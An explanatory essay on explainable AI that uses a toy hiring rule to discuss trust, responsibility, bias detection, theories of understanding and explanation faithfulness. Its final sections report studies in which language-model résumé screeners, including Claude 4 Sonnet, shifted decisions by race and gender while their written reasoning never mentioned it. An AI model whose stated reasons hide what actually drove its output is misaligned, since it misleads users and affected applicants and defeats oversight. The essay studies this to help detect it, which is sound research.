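# Understanding AI explanations: reasonable trust, responsibility and the detection of bias

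## AI-supported decisions and why people ask for explanations

A decision support system is an AI system that recommends, ranks or scores while a person makes the final decision. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, doctors to look for signs of cancer in medical images, and courts to estimate how likely a convicted person is to offend again. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that users can see the input and output but cannot follow what happens in between. Developers often cannot follow what happens inside a neural network either, because its learned weights do not correspond to considerations a person would recognise. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make these systems understandable.

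People usually ask for an explanation of a hiring score because they hope it will help them decide how far to trust the system, hold someone responsible for the decision, and detect bias. Whether explanations do any of this is a separate question, though much of the literature has assumed that they do.

### The case of Herbert and April

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) discuss Herbert, a hiring manager who has to fill an important management position, and April, a Black woman who applies for it. In their first scenario, a fully automated system ranks April last and drops her from the process, perhaps because of her race and gender. No person excluded her, so it is hard to see whom she could blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The paper's remedy begins with Herbert as the human in the loop, who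 receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision.

In a second version of the story, the system shortlists three applicants and leaves April out, though it places her among the top ten. Herbert has read all ten applications and put April in his own top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to shortlist her, and a trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system as reliable. The system may have a bug, or a bias against women of colour. It may also have picked up a pattern that Herbert missed, for instance that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell from a list of three names which of these explains her exclusion.

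Baum and colleagues give their system no formula. To have something to calculate with, let it follow a toy rule:

> Score = 4 × years of experience (counted up to ten) + 30 for a degree − 20 for living in area P

The company invites every applicant who scores at least 50. April has eight years of experience, a degree and an address in P, so she scores 32 + 30 − 20 = 42 points and is not invited. A real system would use dozens to millions of parameters. The rule does not use race, but if most residents of P are Black, the address is a proxy, meaning an input that stands in for a protected attribute. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race or sex, that decisions may not be based on. Baum and colleagues list zip codes, hobbies and the applicant's college among the inputs that can act as proxies.

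### Kinds of explanation

The company could give Herbert the full rule. He could then recompute any score and learn things that April's result alone would not show him. A graduate from P, for example, needs ten years of experience to reach 50 points, while other graduates need five. An applicant without a degree can never reach 50, because experience adds at most 40 points. Researchers call such an explanation global because it covers the system's whole behaviour. It is useful here because the rule is short, whereas a printout of a million parameters would be just as complete but would not help Herbert.

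A feature attribution is local, meaning it concerns a single output. It assigns each input a share of April's score, with +32 for experience, +30 for the degree and −20 for the address. For an additive rule, these shares are the terms of the sum, measured against an applicant with no experience, no degree and an address elsewhere. The shares change with the comparison, so if the other applicant has nine years of experience, April's eight years contribute −4. A reader who does not know the comparison could mistake her experience for a weakness. The list also leaves out the threshold, so April could not tell from the attribution alone how close she came.

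A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. April would have received an invitation if she had ten years of experience, which would have given her a score of 50, or if her address were outside P, which would have given her a score of 62. If the company sends her only the explanation about experience, that explanation is true, and she may reasonably conclude that she should apply again in two years, but she will not learn that her address lowered her score.

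Baum and colleagues favour reason explanations, which set out the considerations that the system treated as counting for or against its recommendation, and how strongly. Here "treated" means only that the information played that part in producing the output, not that the system was aware of it. For April, such an explanation would list her experience and her degree as counting about equally for an invitation, and her address as counting against it about two thirds as strongly as either. With a rule this simple, the result looks like an attribution put into words. The two differ when inputs interact, because one fact can cancel the weight of another without counting against the applicant, and a reason explanation has to distinguish these two roles.

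Most modern systems have no short formula that shows these things, so a common approach is to build a simple stand-in model. LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, takes one case, such as April's application, makes many slightly altered copies of it, runs them through the system and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to those results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The user studies the simple model's weights instead of the system's own workings. In an example from Baum and colleagues, LIME might highlight the snow in a picture that an image classifier has labelled "wolf", and the user can infer that something has gone wrong.

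Such a stand-in is valid only near the case LIME built it for. Under the toy rule, an applicant with fifteen years of experience gets 40 points for it, but one year more or less would not change her score. A stand-in fitted to very similar applicants would therefore give experience a weight of zero.

Language models have added another kind of explanation. A model that ranks applicants can also write a justification, for instance that April's experience falls a little short of what a senior post requires. This justification is a further output of the model, and it may not match what produced the ranking. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produced the output. If April's address affected her ranking, a justification that left it out would read just as well as one that included it.

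### From information to benefit

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of how these explanations could benefit people. It calls something that people want from an AI system or its use a desideratum. In the model, a method such as LIME provides information, the recipient uses it to understand the system better, and her understanding affects how far her desiderata are satisfied. Every benefit in the model therefore depends on understanding. Researchers have stressed the importance of understanding throughout the history of the field, though it sometimes seems to be treated as only one benefit among several. Langer, Oster and colleagues do not try to settle the debate about what understanding is and whether it comes down to abilities such as predicting the system's outputs.

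Context enters the model at two points. Time pressure, workload and stress affect how well a person understands the information in front of her. Her background also matters here, since technical detail that helps an experienced developer can confuse a novice. The stakes, and whether the outcome was in her favor, then affect how much that understanding helps her. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanations changed how fair people found a result only when it had violated their expectations.

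The model is most useful for finding out where an explanation failed. Suppose Herbert receives an explanation and still rejects April because of her address. The method may have listed only her experience and her degree. It may have listed the address too, but Herbert had sixty applications to clear before lunch and did not look. He may have looked but not known who lives in P, or he may have understood the problem but had no authority to override the score. A better explanation method would help only if the address was missing. The links in the model are hypotheses, though, and Langer and colleagues call for experiments on each of them.

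They also distinguish two senses in which a system can satisfy a desideratum. It satisfies the desideratum substantially if it has the property people want, and epistemically for a given person if she can tell whether it has that property. Suppose the desideratum is fairness, and Herbert receives both the full rule and a map showing who lives where. He can now judge that the rule puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, so the desideratum is satisfied epistemically for him, but the rule is as unfair as before. To make it fairer, somebody has to delete the last term, after which April scores 62 and gets her invitation. If the company deletes the term but publishes nothing, the rule becomes fairer in this respect, but neither Herbert nor April can tell.

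According to Langer and colleagues, explanatory information can contribute to the epistemic side of every desideratum, while the substantial side may require rebuilding the system. How closely the two sides are linked depends on the desideratum. For autonomy they nearly coincide, because a user who understands a recommendation better can usually decide more autonomously. For trust, improving the epistemic side can reduce the substantial side, because a user who learns under what conditions the system fails can better judge how far to trust it and may therefore trust it less.

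### How much of this researchers have tested

Langer and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers that present explainability as indispensable for giving people what they want from AI systems, and found more than 100. Most of these papers claimed this benefit without testing it. Their table lists 78 sources on trust. Of these, 67 include no empirical investigation of the claim, two report positive evidence, three report mixed results and six report inconclusive ones, such as an effect that was not statistically significant. The claim is also untested in 31 of the 34 sources on fairness and eight of the nine on responsibility. These proportions are rough because the list is only a sample.

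A later and much larger count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), looks worse still. It found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. A narrower search for phrases that suggest human participants left 253, of which 16 were off topic. Three people read each of the remaining 237 and found some kind of human evaluation in 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

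That figure is probably too low. The narrower search covered only titles and abstracts, and it looked for pairs of words such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. Suh and colleagues reply that correcting even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7 per cent. They also mention an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which Nauta and colleagues found that one in five included an evaluation with users. That share seems too high for the field as a whole, since leading conferences select their papers, but by any of these counts only a minority of methods have been tested with users.

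The tests were often weak. Some of the 128 papers relied on little more than asking participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that had obvious logical flaws. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many used students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts.

### Who wants what

Three desiderata are most directly relevant to a decision like Herbert's. Trust is reasonable when it is based on good reasons to think the system is trustworthy for the task. Responsibility means that someone can appropriately be praised or blamed for the decision. The detection of bias, which is the epistemic side of fairness, means that someone can notice when a recommendation unjustifiably disadvantages people because of a protected attribute or a proxy for one.

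Langer and colleagues sort the people concerned into five classes. In the hiring case, Herbert is a user, April is an affected party, and the company that brought the system in is the deployer. Developers build the system, and regulators set the legal and ethical rules for it. One person can belong to several classes. Their table lists trust as a desideratum of users and deployers, fairness as one of affected parties and regulators, and responsibility as one of regulators alone. When the papers did not say who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a class themselves, mostly by common sense. The result looks too narrow for responsibility, because April wants someone she can blame and Herbert has good reason to care about what others could blame him for.

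Other lists group stakeholders differently. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites the transparency standard IEEE P7001, whose five groups are end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to sorting people by role or level of expertise, because this confuses what people know with what they need. They point out that almost every stakeholder wants to be able to trust the model and assess how biased it may be. They prefer to ask what kind of knowledge a person has (formal, practical or personal) and what it is about (machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the social surroundings). The toy rule supports their view. To see anything wrong with "−20 for area P", Herbert needs to know something about the neighbourhood, and April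 may know it better than the developer does.

### Whether the vocabulary has become clearer

In 2021 Langer and colleagues suspected that authors were using the same word for different desiderata and different words for the same one. Recent work has not settled the terminology. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with practitioners from industry and academia. In 10 of 15 interviews, the practitioners tied "interpretability" to a model's inner workings and used "explainability" as the broader term, but the literature reviewed for the paper showed no consensus. As *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) points out, the EU's AI Act uses a third term, "transparency", broadly to cover technical documentation and system capabilities as well as information that helps deployers interpret an output. *In Terms of Explainability*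 (2026) reviews the existing definitions and proposes unified ones, while Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) calls the names of the desiderata "underspecified", but it sorts the desiderata by what they concern: the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation, the people involved or the institution. In this scheme, fairness is a property of the system, and an explanation is a means of finding out whether the system is fair. The paper therefore lists "detecting bias" separately from fairness and warns against trying to fix a biased system by redesigning its explanations. It also argues that goals such as trust and accountability depend on more basic ones such as faithfulness, but these proposed dependencies are based on expert judgement and nobody has yet tested them on a large scale.

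The same paper is less helpful on trust and responsibility. Its glossary gives "reliance intention" as another name for trust, but relying on a system means acting on its output, whatever one's attitude to the system. Herbert could follow the ranking every day because his boss insists on it, without trusting it at all. For responsibility, the glossary keeps Langer and colleagues' older wording, which covers both letting people remain responsible and increasing "perceived responsibility". Herbert might feel responsible for turning April down without being a fitting target of blame, or be a fitting target without feeling responsible. So when a study reports that explanations increased trust or responsibility, the reader still has to look up what the researchers measured.

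## What it is to understand an explanation

According to Langer and colleagues, every benefit of an explanation depends on understanding, but people use that word for several things. Suppose the company gives Herbert the feature attribution for April's score of 42. He can follow its words and repeat them to a colleague without knowing why April got no invitation. To know why, he has to compare her score with the 50 points she needed and see that she would have passed without the deduction for her address. He would still not understand the system as a whole, because April's case does not show him that experience stops counting after ten years. He may also feel that he understands, whichever of these kinds of understanding he has, and even if he has none.

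### Understanding as a set of abilities

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing understanding by what a person can do with regard to a system. They wanted an account that philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists could share and that experiments could test. It also had to capture people's different needs and show how understanding helps achieve aims such as fairness. They derive six groups of abilities, or "clusters", from earlier work in these disciplines and illustrate them with a hiring case much like Herbert's.

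The most basic kind of understanding is recognizing, which means grasping what a piece of information stands for. Herbert recognizes the output if he knows that 42 is April's score and that it is too low for an invitation. That is enough for him to follow the recommendation, and it requires no insight into how the system works. But people can fail even to recognize information, since a correlation matrix or an unlabelled heatmap may mean nothing to a layperson.

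Assessing means judging accurately when an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or has too high a risk of being inadequate. Sometimes the output and some general knowledge are enough to do this. If a hospital's system gave its lowest score to the only surgeon who had applied for a surgeon's post, anyone could see without an explanation that something was wrong. But April's score of 42 points looks unremarkable, so Herbert can't judge it until he learns about the deduction for her address.

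A person who can predict a system can estimate, at least roughly, what it will output for a given input. Speith and colleagues imagine a job consultant experienced enough to tell April how a company's system will rank her. Under the toy rule, such a consultant could tell a graduate with five years of experience and an address outside P to expect exactly 50 points. An auditor also needs this ability to vouch for how the system will treat future applicants.

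To intervene, a person works backward from a desired result to the change that would bring it about. April could intervene on the input by gaining two more years of experience before she applies again. A developer could intervene on the processing by deleting the last term of the rule. People can learn to predict just by watching inputs and outputs, but to intervene they usually need to know which variables to change.

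Explaining an output means saying what caused it or how the parts of the system work together to produce it. Herbert would give April a partial explanation if he told her about the deduction for her address. A complete one would cover every term of the rule, the cap on experience and the threshold.

The last ability is designing, which means specifying a system's parts and their arrangement so that the whole meets given requirements. A developer who wrote the toy rule by hand and chose each weight for a reason has this ability, but one who trained a neural network does not, on this account, because she cannot specify how the trained network works. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested designing.

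They arrange the clusters as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining on the same level. This order is only a tendency, because the difficulty of each ability depends on the task. Assessing whether one recommendation drew on a protected attribute may be easier than assessing whether the whole system is fair. People can also have a higher ability without a lower one. A developer who can explain every score may not know who lives in area P, and so be unable to judge the deduction. Herbert might see at once that the deduction is unacceptable but be bad at predicting other applicants' scores.

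The philosopher Robbins argues against explainable AI that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could program those considerations directly, without machine learning. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people are often good at judging decisions even when they could not write down the rules for making them. Most of us can tell whether somebody drives well, or whether an animal is a cat, but exact rules for either have proved extremely difficult to formulate. Robbins's argument works for the toy rule, since anyone who can see what is wrong with it could write a better one. It is much less convincing for a system that reads whole applications, because Herbert may recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of the good ones.

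An explanation therefore does not have to take everyone to the top of the pyramid. To plan her next application, April needs to be able to intervene on the input, which she can do without being able to rebuild the system.

### Grasping relations, and the use of simplified models

The ability account draws on a philosophical debate in which many authors describe understanding as a grasp of relations. For Grimm, the object of understanding is a system or structure whose parts depend on one another in various ways. Hills lists abilities that go with understanding why something is so, such as following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about similar cases.

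Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, uses global warming to distinguish knowing why from understanding why. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is getting warmer. But if he cannot say what would happen after a massive volcanic eruption, or if all human activity stopped, he does not yet understand why. Herbert would be in the same position if he had learned only that April was not invited because of her address. To say what would have happened to her with nine years of experience, he has to know how the system treats experience in general. Páez follows Grimm in concluding that understanding a single decision is a local form of understanding the system, and that nobody can understand the decision without understanding some of the system.

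Páez argues that a simplified model can give real understanding even though it is not literally true. This answers the objection that this standard seems impossible to meet for a system with millions of parameters. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. Passengers understand the network better with this map than with an exact one. Scientists use idealised models in a similar way, and Páez borrows the philosopher Elgin's phrase "true enough" for a model that departs from the truth only in ways that do not matter for its purpose.

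A stand-in model of an AI system can work like the subway map on three conditions: it must fit the system well enough, its users must be able to follow it, and they must know where it stops fitting. The last is easy to neglect. A stand-in that gives experience a weight of zero is true enough for an applicant with fifteen years of it, and would badly mislead anyone who applied it to April. (How well a given stand-in fits is a question of faithfulness, and a person can understand a false explanation perfectly well.)

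Páez is stricter than Speith and colleagues about what counts as understanding. Many explanation tools let users change the inputs and watch the outputs. In his view, this yields only weakly supported generalizations, because real reasoning about what the system would do requires some knowledge of how it works. Suppose Herbert tries out applicants with three, five and eight years of experience. He finds that each year adds four points and concludes that fifteen years would add 60, but the toy rule caps the points for experience at 40. Speith and colleagues could reply that Herbert has a limited ability to predict, and that a good test would include an applicant with fifteen years. That is a fair reply, but whoever sets the test must know that there is a cap to look for, and with a neural network the examiner often knows no more than Herbert.

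### Whether understanding consists in abilities

The main philosophical objection to the ability account comes from Krishnan, who raised it in 2020 against a similar view of interpretability. Krishnan wrote that the abilities are "more plausibly a consequence of interpretability" than what interpretability consists in. Speith and colleagues apply the objection to understanding. Suppose Herbert has worked out exactly how the rule treated April and then has an accident that leaves him unable to speak or write. He can no longer explain the decision, but it would be odd to say he has stopped understanding it.

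Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not completely capture the concept of understanding. They say they want a concept that is useful in research on explanations, and that people need the abilities anyway when something morally important is at stake. For example, if Herbert owes April an explanation, an understanding that he cannot express does not help her.

This reply seems right about usefulness, but it doesn't address Krishnan's point about the nature of understanding. That point matters for research because, if abilities are effects of understanding, other things can block them. A person who fails a test may have understood the system but struggled to find the words.

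The opposite worry is that someone could have the abilities without understanding anything, by parroting an explanation or guessing well. When a system has only two equally common outputs, a person who guesses at random gets at least 15 out of 20 predictions right about once in fifty attempts. Speith and colleagues answer that parroting is not really explaining and lucky guessing is not really predicting. Researchers can detect both by asking people to reformulate the explanation or to predict a range of altered cases.

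Krishnan also doubts that understanding is worth defining, and would rather work directly on what people want from AI systems, such as fairness. Speith and colleagues respond that the same abilities are relevant to many of these aims, so studying them together saves effort. They add that people may rely on explanations to find out that a system meets its technical requirements. The second reply holds for the epistemic side of a desideratum, which is whether people can tell that it is met. Krishnan has a better case on the substantial side, which is whether it is in fact met, because a developer can make a system fairer without anyone else understanding it.

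### How researchers test understanding

In the most common test, called forward simulation, participants see several cases with explanations and then predict the system's output for new cases. Another kind of test uses altered inputs. Speith and colleagues describe an experiment in which Piltaver and colleagues gave people a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of questions, and asked which values they would have to change to get a different classification. Herbert could similarly be asked whether April would have received an invitation with one more year of experience. The correct answer is no, since she would have had 46 points, and he cannot find it by repeating what the explanation said.

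Researchers can also ask people to explain the system in their own words. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, did this with 30 participants and an algorithm that the Austrian public employment agency piloted in 2018 but never put into regular use. The algorithm sorted job-seekers by their chances of finding work, and an employee then confirmed or corrected the result. Participants learned about it from a text, a conversation or an interactive display before explaining it. The explanation covered the employee's role as well as the scoring, since understanding a system as a whole can include knowing what people do with its output.

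Schmude and colleagues analysed the answers with a framework from educational research, in which a person who understands something can explain, interpret and apply it, take different perspectives on it, empathise with other people's values, and reflect on her own beliefs. None of Speith and colleagues' six clusters corresponds to self-reflection. This looks like a gap, because the educational framework lists being unaware that one does not understand as a barrier to understanding. Participants could discuss whether the algorithm was fair, and the detail and reasoning of their judgements varied with how well they had understood it. The study cannot show how strong that connection is, because it had only 30 participants and relied on the researchers' own reading of the answers.

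Assessing is harder to test. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw three image classifiers that made the same decisions on five pictures but explained them differently, and had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new data. The researchers selected pictures on which the more accurate classifiers also had the more reasonable explanations. A participant could therefore do well by choosing the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible, but outside the experiment this strategy would fail whenever a poor system gave a plausible explanation.

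Detecting a hidden fault is a tougher test of understanding. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes a study in which a system that answers questions about images was given altered pictures, while participants saw the originals in full colour along with the system's answers and explanations. Participants then judged the system's abilities, including whether it could recognise colours, and had difficulty doing so accurately.

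### Asking people whether they understand

It is much easier to ask people whether they understand. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a careful example of this approach. People use the scale to rate how well they understand a system's inputs, which the field calls features, rather than its explanations. The reasoning is that nobody can make sense of "your personality score was too low" without knowing what a personality score is. Developers could use the ratings to choose understandable inputs before they build a system.

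Rossberg and colleagues recruited 1,440 people from the general population, each of whom rated three of nine features from hiring, lending and medicine, such as a degree, debt or total cholesterol. The final scale has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, each with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Based on the answers, the statements fell into two groups, one about whether people know what the feature means and how it is measured, and the other about whether they consider it a sensible basis for the prediction. A model with a single underlying factor fitted the data much worse than one with two.

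As Rossberg and colleagues state, the scale measures perceived understanding. Nobody had to show that they knew what a feature meant. Herbert could truthfully agree that he knows what "area P" represents (an address) without knowing anything about the people who live there.

The second group of statements raises a different problem. In a focus group, one participant suggested that people should also rate whether a feature was fair, with postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example of a problematic feature. Rossberg and colleagues decided that fairness had nothing to do with understanding a feature. But the finished scale contains the statement "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome". If Herbert learned who lives in P and then disagreed with this statement, the understandability score he gave the feature would fall because he understood it better.

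People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil found that participants felt they knew how everyday objects such as zips and bicycles worked until they had to explain them in detail, when their confidence fell sharply. The researchers called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik and colleagues found a version of the illusion with AI explanations in 2021. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), users who had seen understandable explanations of a model's behaviour felt that they understood it, but did poorly when they had to predict the model's decisions in new cases. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make people feel that a system is more trustworthy without improving their understanding. A company could therefore raise Herbert's satisfaction ratings by giving him more to read.

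### What lay people took from explanations in 2026

Two recent studies tested what people had understood. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to predict how an AI would classify a series of curves. A heatmap on each curve showed which stretch the classification was based on. A peak in that stretch meant class A and a valley meant class B. The rest of the curve contained random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could hardly find the right place without the heatmap. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without feedback. There was no real AI behind the task, so Baer and colleagues knew the correct explanation exactly and could shift the heatmap away from it for some groups.

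The 51 participants whose heatmaps were in exactly the right place predicted 69 per cent of the classifications correctly on average, where guessing would give 50. They were split between people who did very well and people who stayed near chance. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 named the peaks and valleys. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and six named no pattern. In the groups with shifted heatmaps, average accuracy ranged from 52.5 to 62.5 per cent.

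Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern. On the ability account, they could predict but not explain. Krishnan's objection leaves open whether they failed to understand the rule or understood it but couldn't put it into words. Participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they thought they understood, were related to their accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Self-reports were therefore uninformative in the other groups, where people most needed to notice that they had not understood.

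The task was deliberately meaningless, whereas Herbert knows what a degree is and so has more to go on than somebody looking at an unlabelled curve. Participants also had more to work out from the heatmap than they would from an attribution for the toy rule, because the heatmap marked a place without showing what to look for there. Buijsman makes the same point about heatmaps in general, which show which areas are important but not why. The figure of 69 per cent is therefore little guide to hiring, but the study does show that an accurate explanation of a very simple rule can leave most educated readers unable to state the rule.

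Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, used a more familiar setting and looked more closely at how misunderstandings arise. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant called Alex, whose request for a higher credit card limit had received a score of 31. Each person saw three explanations of this score, one at a time. The first was a feature attribution, the second was a counterfactual explanation, and the third was a set of curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. After each one, the interviewer asked the same four questions, though no single explanation could answer all of them.

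| Explanation | What it could tell participants | What participants concluded without support |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which features mattered most, and whether each raised or lowered the score | Which way the score would move if a feature increased (4 of 9); what Alex should change to score 50 (3 of 9) |
| Counterfactual | What Alex could change to score 50 | Which features mattered most (7 of 9); whether a feature had raised or lowered the score (4 of 9); what a further change would do (1 of 9) |
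| Curves | How the score would respond to a change in one feature; what Alex could change to score 50 | Which features mattered most (9 of 9); whether a feature had raised or lowered the score (6 of 9); how other applicants' scores would respond (9 of 9) |

Participants generally understood what an explanation showed. When it did not contain the answer to a question, they seldom said so and instead inferred an answer from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked.

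The toy rule shows why these assumptions fail. If April hears that two more years of experience would have brought her an invitation, she may conclude that her experience counted against her, when it in fact added 32 points. For an applicant with fifteen years of experience, the curve for experience would rise up to ten years and run flat from there on. He might look at the flat stretch around his own fifteen years and think that his experience hardly mattered, although it gave him 40 points. The curve shows what a change would do, which is different from how much the present value contributed. (Xuan and colleagues themselves treat it as sound to add up the effects from several curves. This is safe only if the features do not interact.)

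Nine people are too few for the proportions in the table to mean much. The interviews may also have encouraged some of the guessing, since people tend to assume that an interviewer's question has an answer. The more telling result is that extra information did not reliably help. Participants next saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained every answer, and then questioned a chatbot that could supply further explanations. Many kept to their first reading. One had wrongly read the curves as showing feature importance and, when the attribution seemed to agree, took this as confirmation.

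Xuan and colleagues concluded that people have to hear why an explanation cannot answer their question before they receive one that can. They built a chatbot that does both and tested it in an online study with 316 participants, who became significantly better at recognising conclusions that an attribution or a curve did not support. For April, the chatbot would first point out that the counterfactual describes one way to reach 50 points and cannot show how her experience counted. It would then show her the attribution, in which her experience counts in her favour.

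## Whether the explanation is true of the system

April can understand an explanation perfectly and still learn nothing about why the company turned her down. Suppose she reads that a short management course would have got her an invitation. She understands this, takes the course and applies again. The toy rule has no term for courses, so she still scores 42 points.

That explanation was plausible, meaning that it seemed reasonable to its reader, but it was not faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) distinguishes the two properties. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If Herbert reads that an applicant lost 20 points for her address, he may assume that the explanation tool is broken, because no sensible employer would score people that way. Asking readers how convincing they find an explanation therefore measures only its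 plausibility. To measure faithfulness directly, researchers would need to know how the model reached its output, and nobody knows this for a large neural network.

### Two correct attributions for one score

The toy rule is short enough for anyone to check an explanation against it, but it still does not determine a single correct feature attribution. Suppose no applicant has more than ten years of experience, the average is seven years, 60 per cent of applicants have a degree and 24 per cent live in area P. The average score is then 28 + 18 − 4.8 = 41.2 points. A feature attribution can divide up April's score starting from zero or from this average.

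| | Measured from zero | Measured from the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 41.2 |
| Eight years of experience | +32 | +4 |
| Degree | +30 | +12 |
| Address in P | −20 | −15.2 |
| April's score | 42 | 42 |

Experience looks like the most important factor when measured from zero, but it hardly matters when measured from the average, where the address matters most. Both columns are correct. The left one shows where April's points came from, and the right one shows how she differs from the people she is competing with. Herbert would probably look more closely at the address if he saw the right column.

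He would get yet another answer from a LIME-style stand-in model fitted to applicants very similar to April. It would assign 4 points to each year of experience, 30 to a degree and −20 to the address, so experience would have the smallest weight.

### Disagreement between methods

Real systems leave far more room for disagreement. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) compared four methods that explain a black box's decisions after the fact. They applied all four to the same person and the same trained model, which used 12 inputs to predict income. A version of SHAP, a widely used method that compares a case with a reference group, much as in the right-hand column above, gave a large share to the first input. DiCE, which works with counterfactuals, ranked the ninth input highest.

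A single decision can also have many counterfactual explanations. In a German dataset on credit risk with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. All of them may be true, and whoever sends the letter explaining the decision has to pick one or two.

The choice of model also affects the explanation, even when it barely changes the decisions. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on diabetes data, and the two agreed on 94 per cent of predictions. SHAP still produced different attributions for a patient on whom they agreed. More worryingly, the attributions for a breast cancer classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

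These illustrations do not show how often methods disagree, and Bordt and colleagues say that the methods give very similar results in some cases. Bordt and colleagues also accept that researchers can rule out bad methods, such as those that do not respond to the model at all. But they see no way to call one of the remaining reasonable methods more correct than another, because a complicated model's decision generally has no "true internal reason".

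The toy rule fully describes how April's score is calculated, and each column of the table is accurate. But no single ranking of the factors by importance holds for everything she might be compared with. A company could remove much of the confusion by stating the comparison next to the numbers, though it would still have to decide which comparison to use.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

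Bordt and colleagues think this freedom is harmless, and sometimes useful, in what they call cooperative contexts, where everyone wants the same thing. For example, a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to find the tool's mistakes, so it has good reason to choose the most revealing explanation. In an adversarial context, the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests, as when a bank refuses a loan and the customer wants to contest the refusal.

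April's case is adversarial in this sense. She wants to find out whether the company treated her unfairly, and the company would prefer an explanation that she can't contest. It chooses the model, the explanation method, the settings and often the reference group, and each choice can change which factor looks important. In a small example by Bordt and colleagues, changing only the reference group moved nearly all of the attribution from one factor to another. April could not object that the company's choice was wrong, because there is no standard for the right choice. Companies can also deliberately make the explanations of a biased system look innocent, but the problem exists even without deceit, because a company can pick the most flattering of several accurate explanations.

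An outside examiner could check the explanations only if she could feed cases into the system and see what comes out. Bordt and colleagues argue that with this access she no longer needs the explanations, because she can test the decisions themselves for signs of discrimination. They advise her to ignore the company's explanations and design her own tests.

This seems right for an examiner with time and access, though calling the explanations "useless" at that point is too strong. She has to decide what to test, and an attribution that lists the address could give her the idea. April has no such access and may have nothing but the explanation. The company wants Herbert to hire well, which gives it a reason to inform him, but it may not want him to write down that its system penalises people for living in P.

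### The reasons that language models write

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of a language model's written reasons depends on the model and the task. Later experiments on hiring and lending have mostly used the kind of direct test that Bordt and colleagues recommend. The researchers change one detail of an application, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the model's reasons mention that detail.

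In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen real information technology résumés, changing the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple set-up, the models treated the versions almost alike. But when the prompt included a description of a real company and its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black and female candidates, so these models would have been more likely to favour April than to exclude her, though Herbert would still have wanted to know about the bias.

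The models' stated reasons did not reveal their bias. Where a model invited candidates from different groups at significantly different rates, Karvonen and Marks searched its reasons by keyword and had another model read them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge the signal for any of them.

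Karvonen and Marks also changed the internal activity of the models whose inner workings they could access. They found one direction in that activity that separated Black from white candidates and another that separated men from women, then moved the activity for every résumé to the midpoint along each direction. The gaps between groups usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. This is good evidence that information about race and gender had influenced the decisions.

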